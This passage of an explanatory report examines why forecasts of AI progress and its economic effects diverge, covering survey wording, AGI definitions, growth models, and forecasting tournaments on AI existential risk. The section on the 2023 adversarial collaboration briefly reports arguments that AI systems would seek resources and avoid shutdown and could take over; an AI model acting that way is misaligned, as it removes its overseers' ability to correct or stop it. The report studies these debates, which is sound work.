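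Wording doesn't always matter this much. The research project AI Impacts, which runs the survey, also asked about human extinction or similarly bad outcomes from AI in four ways. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the median answer was 5% on three questions and 10% on the other. This agreement may be weaker evidence than it looks, since 5% is a natural choice for anyone who thinks such an outcome is unlikely but can't rule it out.

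Framing effects are also less of a problem when researchers repeat a question in the same words. If a question makes people give late dates, it will probably do so every time, so the change between surveys is still informative. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the one for occupations 48 years. AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in 2024 and published the results as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*. We can be more confident about the shift toward earlier dates than about which year researchers really expect.

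### Forecasting what a panel will say

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute wanted to know whether the experts on its LEAP panel expected slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, for example, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize and does years of research in days or weeks. But people in 2030 may disagree about which scenario came true, which would make the forecasts impossible to score. The Institute therefore asked the experts to forecast what percentage of LEAP panelists would choose each scenario as the best match.

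The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Institute reported as experts seeing a 23% chance of it. A reader on an online forum noticed that these percentages might not be probabilities, and another worked through the error in detail. A predicted share of votes is different from a chance of winning. Someone who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

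The best answer to the Institute's question is

expected share = p × a + (1 − p) × b

where p is the expert's credence in rapid progress, a is the share of panelists who would choose "rapid" if it happened, and b is the share who would choose it if it didn't. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress only a 5% chance. This expert thinks 80% of the panel would recognize it, but also that 20% would choose "rapid" even if progress had been slower. The answer is 0.05 × 80% + 0.95 × 20% = 23%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance and trusts the panel more, expecting only 4% to choose "rapid" by mistake. That answer is 0.25 × 80% + 0.75 × 4%, which is also 23%. One expert thinks rapid progress is five times as likely as the other does, but their answers are identical.

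The question can also lead experts who agree about AI progress to give different answers. Two experts might both give rapid progress a 10% chance. If one expects the panel to judge perfectly, that expert should answer 10%. If the other expects 80% of the panel to choose "rapid" when it happens and 30% to choose it when it doesn't, that expert should answer 35%.

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. The formula is right for this question because the Institute penalized the square of each error, which rewards people for giving the average of the outcomes they expect. If it had penalized the size of each error instead, the first expert should have answered 20%, the share expected in 95% of cases. Few people would do this calculation during a long survey, especially since the question and its scenarios filled more than three pages. One superforecaster on the panel later admitted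 misreading the question. The 23% may therefore be an average of some people's predicted shares and other people's probabilities.

Panelists also had to predict votes on which of only three scenarios was the best match. Even the slow scenario included household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. "Slow" was still the closest choice for anyone who expected much less progress, so a vote for it would not mean the voter thought the scenario had come true.

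The Institute corrected its report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. It also pointed out that this was a single question and that several pieces of evidence supported each of its main findings. The Institute had a good reason to ask about the panel, since nobody can check a forecast that has no agreed outcome. The reader who explained the error suggested asking experts two questions instead, one about how likely they think rapid progress is and one about how the panel will vote. The Institute could score the answers to the second question.

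The Institute's 2026 question about AGI is clearer because experts estimate the probability that more than half of the panelists will agree that AGI exists. But it still combines a forecast about AI with a forecast about the panelists' opinions. An expert who expects AGI to arrive in 2040 and colleagues to take five years to accept it should answer 2045.

### Most likely dates and medians

People can also misunderstand a forecast because they don't know which part of it they are looking at. In April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described in *AI 2027* how superhuman AI might arrive within a few years. That November they added a note "to prevent misunderstandings", explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for AGI when they published the scenario, but that their medians were "somewhat longer".

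To see how this can happen, imagine a forecaster in early 2025 with these probabilities:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Total so far |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 5% | 5% |
| 2026 | 10% | 15% |
| 2027 | 15% | 30% |
| 2028 | 12% | 42% |
| 2029 | 9% | 51% |
| 2030 or later, or never | 49% | 100% |

A forecaster might consider 2027 the most likely year for AGI, giving no single later year more than 15%, but have a median of 2029 and see a 70% chance that AGI will *not* have arrived by the end of 2027. If 2028 begins without AGI, the forecaster will be only mildly surprised, while someone who knew only the most likely year might think the forecast had failed. Forecasts of AGI are often lopsided in this way, since AGI can't arrive before today but could take a very long time.

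LEAP's median of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave only an 80% chance. For someone who shares the panel's median views, the overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the chance under that assumption reaches 62.5% (0.5/0.8). That is halfway between the panel's 50% for 2050 and its 75% for 2065, so that person's overall median is about 2057. A headline that contrasts "2027" with "2050" would compare one group's most likely year with another group's median on the assumption that AGI arrives this century.

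### What counts as AGI

Definitions of AGI differ in several ways at once:

| Definition | Standard to beat | Work covered | Cost | Must be on sale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | Human workers | Every task | Lower than human workers | No |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 90th-percentile professional | 90% of non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation | Up to five times human labor | Yes |
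| Sarma and colleagues | Human level | Most economically valuable work | Not specified | Not specified |

Including the word "every" in a forecasting question can greatly change the answer. Suppose there are 100 occupations, and each has an independent 95% chance of being automatable by 2040. The chance that all of them will be automatable by then is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, while the chance that at least 90 will be is about 99%. Real occupations are not independent, because one advance in AI may help with many of them, so the true difference would be smaller. But a forecaster asked when every occupation will be automatable should still give a later date than one asked about most occupations.

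When a question about AI progress includes physical work, forecasters add the time they expect robotics to lag behind software. Some experts think advanced AI would solve robotics quickly and others expect it to take decades, so including physical work also increases their disagreement.

Cost limits can matter too. If a system can do the work at 40 times the cost of a human worker, and its cost halves every year, it will meet the Institute's limit after three years but take more than five to become cheaper than the worker. A requirement that the system be on sale adds time if its developer first keeps it for internal use. The Institute does make one part of its test easier by comparing AI with professionals' performance in 2025, so the standard won't rise as people get better tools.

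Even one organization can use more than one definition. In a footnote to its 2026 results, the Institute describes AGI as a commercial system that exceeds "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks. Beating the best person is harder than beating the 90th-percentile professional, but doing so on the vast majority of tasks is easier than doing so on 90% of the tasks in every occupation, so it's hard to say which version would come first.

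Comparing definitions can sometimes show that a disagreement is real. Lifland and colleagues forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks. That is a higher standard of skill than the Institute's, so if the two groups basically agreed, Lifland and colleagues would expect to see it later than the panel expects AGI. They expect it much sooner. The Institute's requirements about cost, sale and the panel's agreement could explain a delay of some years, but they could explain a gap this large only if experts expected superhuman systems to stay unaffordable, unavailable or unrecognized for more than a decade.

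### When everyone answers the same question

If different questions explained most of the disagreement, people who answered the same one should mostly agree. The raw responses that Adamczewski published show that they don't. In this table, 70% of respondents to each question gave an answer between the low and high figures:

| Question | Low | Median | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 50% chance of machines doing every task | 7 | 20 | 50 |
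| Chance of this within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Years until a 50% chance of machines doing every occupation | 20 | 70 | 200 |
| Chance of this within 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% |

Changing "task" to "occupation" in the question multiplied the median number of years by 3.5. But among people who answered the same question, the high figure is still about seven times the low one for tasks and ten times for occupations.

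We can use these figures to estimate roughly how much of the disagreement comes from the wording. If we assume that the logarithms of the answers follow a bell curve, and mix equal numbers of answers to the two questions about years, the difference between the questions accounts for about 27% of the variance. The other 73% comes from differences between people who answered the same question. A reader who didn't know that there were two questions would therefore overestimate how much the researchers disagreed, but most of the disagreement would remain if they had all answered the same one.

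AI researchers don't seem to realize how much their views differ. Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how much they thought they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about when machines would be able to do every task. Only 10% said "a lot", and 44% said "not much".

The calculation may still understate the effect of different interpretations, because people can read the same sentence differently. Adamczewski found that forecasts for full automation by 2080 or 2100 fell into two large groups, near 0% and near 100%. The two groups may have opposite views about AI, or one may have been thinking about what machines could do and the other about whether society would let them do it. Answers to the question about tasks did not split this way.

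Experts have less room to interpret a question differently when its outcome is measurable. LEAP asked when AI would first complete software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate on METR's benchmark. The median date was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. But the three groups' median forecasts for the longest horizon AI would reach by the end of 2026 were all between 3 and 3.5 hours. Both questions used the same measure, but the first also required the groups to predict progress after 2026.

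## The view that the disagreement is about how AI and the economy work

People who answer the same clear question still disagree, so part of the dispute is probably about how AI and the economy work. Clearer definitions won't resolve a disagreement between two experts who already define AGI the same way and agree about what today's systems can do, but have different views of what makes AI improve and how better AI affects the economy.

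An economist who forecasts ordinary growth in 2050 might think that AI will soon stop improving, or might expect extremely capable AI but think that it will hardly change growth. Finding out which requires separate questions about AI's progress and its effects.

### Forecasts with and without rapid progress

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, did this with five groups: 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took eight hours on average. Participants gave probabilities for three scenarios, much like LEAP's, of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone uses it:

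- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and robots can help in any home or factory.

An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable as a person. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Everyone then forecast the economy overall and under each scenario. These are the median forecasts of annual US economic growth, with company employees and policy researchers combined as "AI experts":

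| Group | 2025–29, overall | 2025–29, if rapid | 2045–49, overall | 2045–49, if rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| US public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The median economist thinks that even AI that outperforms people at most tasks would add only about one percentage point to economic growth. The effect on work would be larger. About 62% of American adults now have a job or are looking for one, and economists expect that share to fall to 58% in 2050, or to 55% if AI progresses rapidly. To explain the modest growth, they most often pointed to slow adoption, citing electricity, cars and personal computers as precedents. They also mentioned an aging population, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips.

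Karger and colleagues conclude that the groups differ less from one another than the individuals within them do. This is clearly true of the overall forecasts. For 2045–49, the group medians lie between 2.5% and 3.0%, while a quarter of AI experts forecast 2.1% or less and another quarter 5.5% or more. It is less true of the rapid scenario, where the median AI expert's forecast of 5.3% is higher than the forecasts of three quarters of economists. Even there, a quarter of AI experts forecast 3.1% or less, which is below the median economist's forecast.

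### Splitting the disagreement into pace and effects

LEAP's researchers had divided the variance of forecasts into each person's own uncertainty and disagreement between people. Karger and colleagues also divided it by scenario, which gives four parts:

total variance = uncertainty about effects + disagreement about effects + uncertainty about pace + disagreement about pace

"Effects" here means the outcome once the scenario is known, and "pace" means which scenario will happen. Disagreement about pace has a simple formula:

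(R − S)² × variance of p

where R is the pooled average forecast with rapid progress, S is the average without it, and p is each expert's probability of rapid progress.

In the researchers' example, expert A gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects 8% growth with it and 2% without. Expert B gives it a 10% chance and expects 6% growth with it and 2.4% without. Both are fairly sure of these growth figures. Weighting each figure by the probability the expert gives that scenario produces average growth of 7.6% with rapid progress (R) and 2.24% without it (S). The two experts' probabilities of rapid progress each lie 0.15 from their average, so disagreement about pace comes to (7.6 − 2.24)² × 0.15², or about 0.65. That is 11% of the total variance, compared with 3% for disagreement about effects, so these two experts differ mainly about how fast AI will improve.

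If both thought rapid progress would add just one percentage point to growth, the gap between their 40% and 10% probabilities for it would contribute only 0.02 to the variance instead of 0.65. Disagreement about AI progress leads to disagreement about growth only if people expect that progress to affect growth.

The real economists resemble this second pair:

| Forecast | Uncertainty about effects | Disagreement about effects | Uncertainty about pace | Disagreement about pace |
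|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists, growth, 2030 | 78.7% | 16.1% | 4.9% | 0.3% |
| Economists, growth, 2050 | 75.3% | 19.4% | 5.0% | 0.3% |
| Economists, share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 56.7% | 39.7% | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| AI experts, growth, 2050 | 65.1% | 31.1% | 3.3% | 0.4% |
| AI experts, share of adults in the labor force, 2050 | 34.0% | 61.7% | 3.6% | 0.7% |

In every row, disagreement about effects is more than 50 times as large as disagreement about pace. A comparison with LEAP is consistent with this. When LEAP's economists answered a shorter version of the survey in February 2026, their median probability of rapid progress was 20%, twice that of the economists in the main study, but their median growth forecast for 2025–29 was the same, at 2.5%.

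The method exaggerates the contrast somewhat. It combines the slow and moderate scenarios, so it counts disagreement over which of the two will happen as disagreement about effects. Economists differed widely on the slow scenario's probability, with a quarter giving it 17% or less and another quarter 60% or more. But their growth forecasts for the two scenarios were only about 0.6 points apart, and a rough calculation suggests that disagreement over which will happen contributes about 1% of the total variance for 2030, which is more than the 0.3% in the table but far below 16%.

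The results for 2050 have a more serious problem because the scenarios only describe AI in 2030. Two economists who both assume the rapid scenario may have very different ideas of what AI will be able to do 20 years later, and the calculation treats this disagreement about progress as disagreement about effects. The 2030 results mostly avoid this problem, but AI that arrives near the end of 2030 could hardly affect average growth from 2025 to 2029. The researchers also capped growth at 10% a year so that a few extreme forecasts would not dominate. The cap removes much of the difference between ordinary and explosive growth, which is the subject of the best-known dispute.

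Even if the main disagreement is about effects, it may come from different priors. Karger and colleagues write that the economists' reasons depended more on "priors about economics and institutions" than on the scenario they were told to assume. Stating a causal model still helps, because it has consequences people can check sooner. For example, if slow reorganization holds growth back, companies that already use the best AI should take years to get much more out of it.

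### Cunningham's case that the dispute is about AI

Karger and colleagues present their result as a challenge to Tom Cunningham, who had argued that "The disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics." Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) compared 14 published forecasts, which ranged from 0.07 to 30 percentage points of extra growth a year and were based on very different assumptions about AI. Daron Acemoglu, whose forecast was the lowest, assumed that AI would affect 20% of tasks and that companies would profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. With labor costs 27% lower on each automated task, productivity would rise by at most 0.71% over the decade. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh got 18% annual growth by assuming that AI could do every task within 20 years.

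This comparison is good evidence that published forecasts describe different kinds of AI, but it doesn't show that forecasters would agree if they described the same kind. Acemoglu's estimate is proportional to the share of tasks automated, so raising that share from 4.6% to 100% would increase the gain to only about 15% over ten years, or 1.4% a year. The formula is meant for small changes, and Acemoglu might well use a different one for AGI. But getting from 1.4% to 18% a year requires another economic idea, such as machines producing more machines.

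The two studies also asked different people. Few of Karger and colleagues' participants expected explosive growth, while Cunningham included models built to study it. Both conclusions could be correct. The economists surveyed may disagree with each other mostly about AI's effects, while economists as a group may disagree with the most optimistic technologists mostly about how capable AI will become.

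People may also find it hard to imagine the scenario they are asked to assume. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) admits to working on the economics of AI for two years without really asking what would happen if computers could do everything people can. Cunningham now thinks this might happen, and that if it did, "things would go bananas". If a specialist can take two years to consider this seriously, some participants who agreed to assume rapid progress may still have pictured something much like today's AI.

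### Production bottlenecks

The main argument for modest growth is that some tasks, called weak links, hold back output however much the others improve. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Chad Jones (2026) gives the example of inverting a matrix. Computers do this routine calculation almost instantly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, calculate how much they matter. Suppose AI makes some tasks free and unlimited, and these tasks account for a share s of the economy. Total output is then multiplied by

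(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how well more of one task can make up for less of another. If σ is below 1, every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use σ = 0.3.

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by about 1%. Cognitive work is an estimated third of the economy, and the effect of making it unlimited and free depends on σ, which measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. Output would rise by less than 20% if σ is 0.3, by 50% if it is 0.5, and by almost 240% if it is 0.75. If σ is 1, no task is essential and output becomes infinite. Two economists who agree about what AI will be able to do can therefore expect very different economic effects if they disagree about σ.

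These are one-time gains from automating a fixed set of tasks. In the growth model that Clancy cites, automation also spreads by speeding up research. Jones and Tonetti run the model with two sets of values. The first follows American business since 1950, when machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers. With these values, growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075. The second makes the whole economy behave like the computer industry, where machines improved 9.5 points a year faster than workers. In this version, growth reaches about 6% in 2030 and almost 10% in 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless people must always do some tasks. However, this version starts with growth of 4.2% a year, about twice the actual rate.

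Both versions depend on how fast machines took over tasks in the past. Jones and Tonetti estimated this by asking ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and judge how far machines had taken over each one at various dates, a measurement they call "heroic". If automation had been half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum lead of machines over workers in American business would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

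Their first version also shows why waiting for data may not settle the disagreement. Growth explodes if machines eventually do every task and falls to about 0.5% a year if people must always do 3% of them, but it looks the same in both cases for the next 75 years.

Coey, responding to an earlier draft, thinks the model leaves out what is special about AI. In the model, new ideas improve machines at every task at once, but real companies would have strong reasons to work on the bottlenecks. The model also has no "digital workers" of the kind Besiroglu expects companies to manufacture, even though slowly improving human labor holds back growth in the model.

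Coey also doubts that AI would leave the process of discovery unchanged. In the version of the model where machines take over more and more tasks but never quite all of them, growth explodes if a quantity called Φ is above 1, and Φ is 0.95 with the values for American business. Φ is proportional to λ/(1 − φ), where λ measures how much extra research spending speeds up discovery, and φ is negative if each discovery makes the next one harder. Jones and Tonetti set λ at 1 and φ at −2. If AI made it slightly easier to build on earlier discoveries and raised φ to −1.8, Φ would increase to about 1.02. Growth would eventually explode, but not soon, since that takes about 40 years even in the computer version, where Φ is about 2.

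Defenders of the model can reply that digital workers help only with tasks they can do. Jones and Tonetti give examples of work that people may keep for decades, such as running a kindergarten classroom or helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night. Whether people keep it depends on whether AI and robots will be able to do such work and whether people will want them to. A dispute that began in economics therefore depends partly on AI's capabilities, as Cunningham would expect.

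Another critic, Bayesian Investor, comes close to saying so in the 2026 blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth*. The blogger finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects automation to come much earlier, and predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the fastest scenario of the version the post discusses.

### Biological anchors

Forecasts of AI's progress can depend just as heavily on one number. The best-known example is the biological anchors model, from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 draft report for Open Philanthropy. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, using biological comparisons such as the computation a human brain does as a person grows up. Cotra then projected when someone could afford that much, given cheaper chips, larger budgets and more efficient training methods. Cotra's median estimate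 was about 2050.

An example with invented round numbers shows how sensitive such a model is to growth rates. Suppose that in 2020 the required training took about a trillion times more computing than people could afford, a gap of 40 doublings. If the computing people can afford doubles every two years and better methods double its value every two years, the gap closes by one doubling a year and the training becomes affordable in 2060. If better methods instead double its value every eight months, the gap closes by two doublings a year and the date is 2040. Changing that one rate moves the forecast by 20 years, even with the same assumptions about brains and budgets. At the slower rate, misjudging the required computing by a factor of a thousand would move the date by only ten years.

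Something like this seems to have happened to Cotra. A 2026 post-mortem on the blog Astral Codex Ten attributed most of the error to training methods improving much faster than Cotra had assumed. The other parameters had turned out roughly right.

A reader objected that the number may not have been the real cause. The reader suggested that social pressure may have determined in advance what date would sound reasonable, and that Cotra would then have adjusted something else if the number had been right. When Cotra later moved the forecast earlier, the changes came mostly from further thought and conversation rather than from events, and none was simply a higher estimate of progress in training methods. The reader took this as a sign that the model had left plenty of room for choice. Another participant replied that Cotra had little freedom to choose a different value, because only one study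 of such progress existed at the time, and that even rounding its figure up would have given too late a date.

The reply is convincing about that parameter, and the reader makes a good point about models in general. Forecasters usually recheck their inputs when an answer seems absurd but may not when it seems plausible, so the result can depend as much on their priors as on the calculation.

### Two colleagues at Epoch AI

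In March 2025, the research group Epoch AI released *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a long conversation between two of its researchers, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett. The conversation is useful because they worked in the same place with much the same data. Asked when US economic growth would rise above 5% and stay there, Barnett gave a median of 10 to 15 years and Erdil gave 30 to 35.

They agreed that AI was then brilliant at mathematics and clumsy at everyday work such as using a web browser. Erdil thought this clumsiness revealed a fundamental weakness in what they called agency, the ability to plan, notice mistakes and change course. One of Erdil's examples was a puzzle with a password hidden in one of 16 files. The rules imply that if any file is empty, so are all lower-numbered files. The password must therefore be in the last file, but the models of the time opened files more or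 less at random. Erdil saw no trend line for agency like the ones for mathematics and coding. Everyday competence had also evolved over a far longer period than the ability to do algebra, which suggested everyday competence might be harder to build.

Barnett expected agency to improve as other abilities had. AI had mastered games, then language, then mathematics, each after researchers found a suitable method and used enough computing power. He thought perhaps only one or two major abilities remained.

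Barnett and Erdil drew different conclusions from the same arithmetic. The computing power used to train AI had grown by about nine orders of magnitude (a billionfold) in a decade, during which AI had mastered roughly three areas. Erdil thought there might be room for three more orders of magnitude by 2030, enough at that rate for one more area. If Barnett is right that only one or two areas remain, mastering one more would leave at most one. Erdil expected new problems to emerge as old ones were solved, so the next area mastered might not even include agency.

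This explains why new results had moved Erdil only part of the way toward Barnett's date. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, Erdil, Cotra and Kokotajlo gave median estimates of when AI could do 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo said four years, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, although each had spent at least hundreds of hours on the question. By 2025 Erdil had come down to about 30 years, having underestimated both progress in mathematics and the growth of AI companies' revenue. Barnett asked why Erdil didn't adopt a date close to Barnett's. But if mathematics and agency are separate problems, success at one is only weak evidence about the other. The METR results from 2026, in which AI completed software tasks that take people many hours, are more direct evidence about agency and favor Barnett, but computers can often check software work.

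Erdil did not fully trust formal models either. A week before the podcast came out, Epoch announced an economic model with Erdil as first author (Grilo, 2025, *Is it 3 Years, or 3 Decades Away?*). With its standard settings, the world economy grows by 30% a year by 2035, which would be one of the most optimistic forecasts in the field. According to Cunningham, Erdil did not personally expect anything like that in the United States within ten years, and explained that the model itself might be wrong.

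### What laboratory staff can see

Erdil and Barnett disagreed even though they shared their information, but employees of AI companies know things that outsiders don't. They use models before release, hear about failed training runs and see how much AI speeds up their own research. Outsiders rarely get a full view of this, and when METR did, Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence from the public report.

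Private evidence could justify a large gap between two people's estimates. An employee and an outsider might both start by giving AGI by 2032 a 20% chance. If only the employee then sees results that are six times as likely if AGI arrives by 2032 as if it doesn't, the employee should move to 60%. Both estimates would be reasonable, at least until the outsider heard the employee's.

But evidence about a new model usually doesn't stay private for long. Once the company releases the model, outsiders can test it, and the gap should shrink. Kokotajlo was working at OpenAI when he gave the four-year median in 2023. By March 2025, the public had spent months using models that OpenAI was still developing during that dialogue, but Erdil's median for remote jobs remained about 30 years. What Kokotajlo had seen early can't have been the main reason for a difference that large.

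In the March 2026 survey, AI experts and economists differed only slightly in their expectations about progress. The median AI expert gave the rapid scenario a 15% chance, and the median economist gave it 10%. The comparison is a weak test, because the AI experts included policy researchers, and many of the company employees may never have seen a leading laboratory's unreleased models. A larger gap would also have been hard to interpret, since people who expect rapid progress are probably more likely to join an AI company.

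The two groups disagreed more about economic growth in the late 2040s if AI progress is rapid, and early access to a model provides little evidence about that. Some relevant private evidence is outside the laboratories. For example, a hospital manager who has spent three years replacing a scheduling system knows something about how fast organizations change that an AI researcher may never have needed to learn.

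## Whether structured argument between opponents closes the gap

If experts disagree because they have never had to answer each other's best arguments, a long, well-organized debate should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute has tested this twice, in a large tournament in 2022 and a smaller study in 2023. The tournament covered threats to humanity in general, and the later study covered the danger from AI. Neither focused on how fast AI will advance, so only some of the lessons apply to forecasts of progress.

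### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change or existential risk in general. They first made forecasts alone, then in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, then in mixed teams, and finally after reading another team's reasoning. As *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* explains, the Institute gave people an incentive to predict accurately and also to write explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. (The post gives the sizes of the two groups the other way round.)

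Rewarding explanations that improve accuracy discourages empty rhetoric, but it works best on questions that resolve soon. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, warned that forecasters in this field get very slow feedback and that good short-term proxies for distant outcomes are hard to find.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that AI experts and superforecasters debated for four months without either side materially moving the other. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. On the question closest to AI progress, whether economic growth would exceed 15%, the groups moved apart. The superforecasters' median halved to 2.5% while the experts' stayed at 25%, so the ratio of the experts' odds to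 the superforecasters' rose from about 6 to 13. Neither group had an obvious reason to defer to the other, and they later proved about equally accurate on 38 near-term questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

Some readers blamed the participants. Scott Alexander suggested that many of them had never met the arguments about extinction before, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. McCluskey also admitted that he had almost forgotten that smart people thought recent AI was mostly hype, and that he was unprepared to explain why they were wrong. Another participant said that team discussions tailed off over the months.

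### The 2023 adversarial collaboration

The Institute designed its next study partly to meet these objections. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes how 22 people argued for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics", nine superforecasters and two domain experts, had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the Institute expected to put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI above 10%. The study defined an existential catastrophe as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

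The skeptics prepared by reading a series of essays on AI by Holden Karnofsky, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy. Both sides debated on a private forum, and each participant had a video call with an opponent every two weeks. On these calls, they summarized each other's views and looked for cruxes, questions whose answers would change their minds. Staff moderated about 35 of these hour-long calls and intervened when the forum turned combative. Most skeptics also attended three question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, compared with 31 hours for the median concerned participant.

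These were their probabilities that AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100:

| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The gap between the medians shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20. The odds implied by the concerned median fell from 333 times those implied by the skeptical median to 208 times. But the debate may have caused little of this change. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six attributed this to how policymakers and the public were responding to AI. OpenAI had released GPT-4 in March, and by late May leading figures in the field had signed a public warning about extinction from AI. Only one of the six clearly credited the debate,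 which had made an AI takeover that doesn't kill everyone seem more likely.

The skeptics revised their estimates both up and down. One raised their estimate after a discussion of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all seek resources and avoid shutdown. The same skeptic later lowered it because new regulation might hold back open-source AI, and ended at 2%, down from 3%.

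The study had no comparison group that followed the news for two months without debating, so we can't tell how much of the movement the debate caused. Only the skeptics got reading material and expert sessions presenting the other side's case, so the study is a better test of whether exposure to opposing arguments worries skeptics than of whether it reassures concerned participants.

Open Philanthropy funded the study, suggested reading for the skeptics, and recommended many of the concerned participants, so critics could reasonably ask whether other concerned experts would have argued differently. The Institute also chose people who disagreed strongly and seemed likely to collaborate well, so typical experts might converge more or less than these did.

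Adversarial collaborations on other subjects rarely end with one side adopting the other's view either. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in them. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, and 24% reported that nobody's had. The remaining 41% or so said it was complicated, often because both theories had become more refined.

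Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the stalemate: the groups didn't understand each other, they expected different things by 2030, they expected different things in the longer run, or they had different worldviews.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

After the study, each participant listed the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics argued that many things would have to go wrong together, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants gave nearly the same list when describing the skeptics' position. The skeptics could also state the concerned participants' arguments that nobody knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what people want, that competition may make companies careless, and that base rates are little help with something unprecedented.

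Being able to list an argument is fairly weak evidence of understanding it, since a person can repeat it accurately without seeing why anyone finds it convincing. Three concerned participants were dissatisfied with the skeptics, and some on both sides thought their opponents had misunderstood them. Narayanan and Kapoor warn in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that it is hard to understand one worldview while committed to another. But after a median of 80 hours, it is no longer plausible that the skeptics hadn't heard the arguments.

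### How to measure a crux

If the groups disagree because they expect different things by 2030, learning what happened by 2030 should reduce their disagreement. Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes each on the 33 most promising and about an hour each on four questions the researchers had worked out in more detail. They estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The researchers then calculated what each person's estimate of the likelihood of a catastrophe should be if the event didn't happen.

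The study's first measure is the value of information, which is how much someone expects to learn about catastrophe from the answer to a crux:

value of information = c × D(u₁, u) + (1 − c) × D(u₀, u)

Here c is the probability of the crux and u is the person's current credence in a catastrophe. That credence becomes u₁ if the crux happens and u₀ if it doesn't. D is the expected cost, under a logarithmic scoring rule, of keeping the old credence when the new one is right:

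D(x, u) = x log(x/u) + (1 − x) log((1 − x)/(1 − u))

A question has zero value if its answer wouldn't change the person's credence. For example, in the study's data, which are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a skeptic with the alias Eve gave severe AI-assisted cyberattacks a 15% chance, but would put the risk of catastrophe at 3% whether or not they happened.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a good crux with two people who each think it has a 20% chance of happening. The first puts the chance of a catastrophe at 25%, which would fall to 6.2% if the crux happened and rise to 29.7% if it didn't. The second puts it at 1%, which would rise to 3.37% if the crux happened and fall to 0.41% if it didn't. Each person's possible new probabilities, weighted by their likelihood, have to average to the old one (for the first person, 0.2 × 6.2 + 0.8 × 29.7 = 25). By the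 formula, the first person would learn about 5% as much from the crux as from finding out for certain whether a catastrophe will happen, and the second about 9.5% as much. That is roughly how informative the median participant in each group found their own best question.

### Why shared expectations can't close the gap

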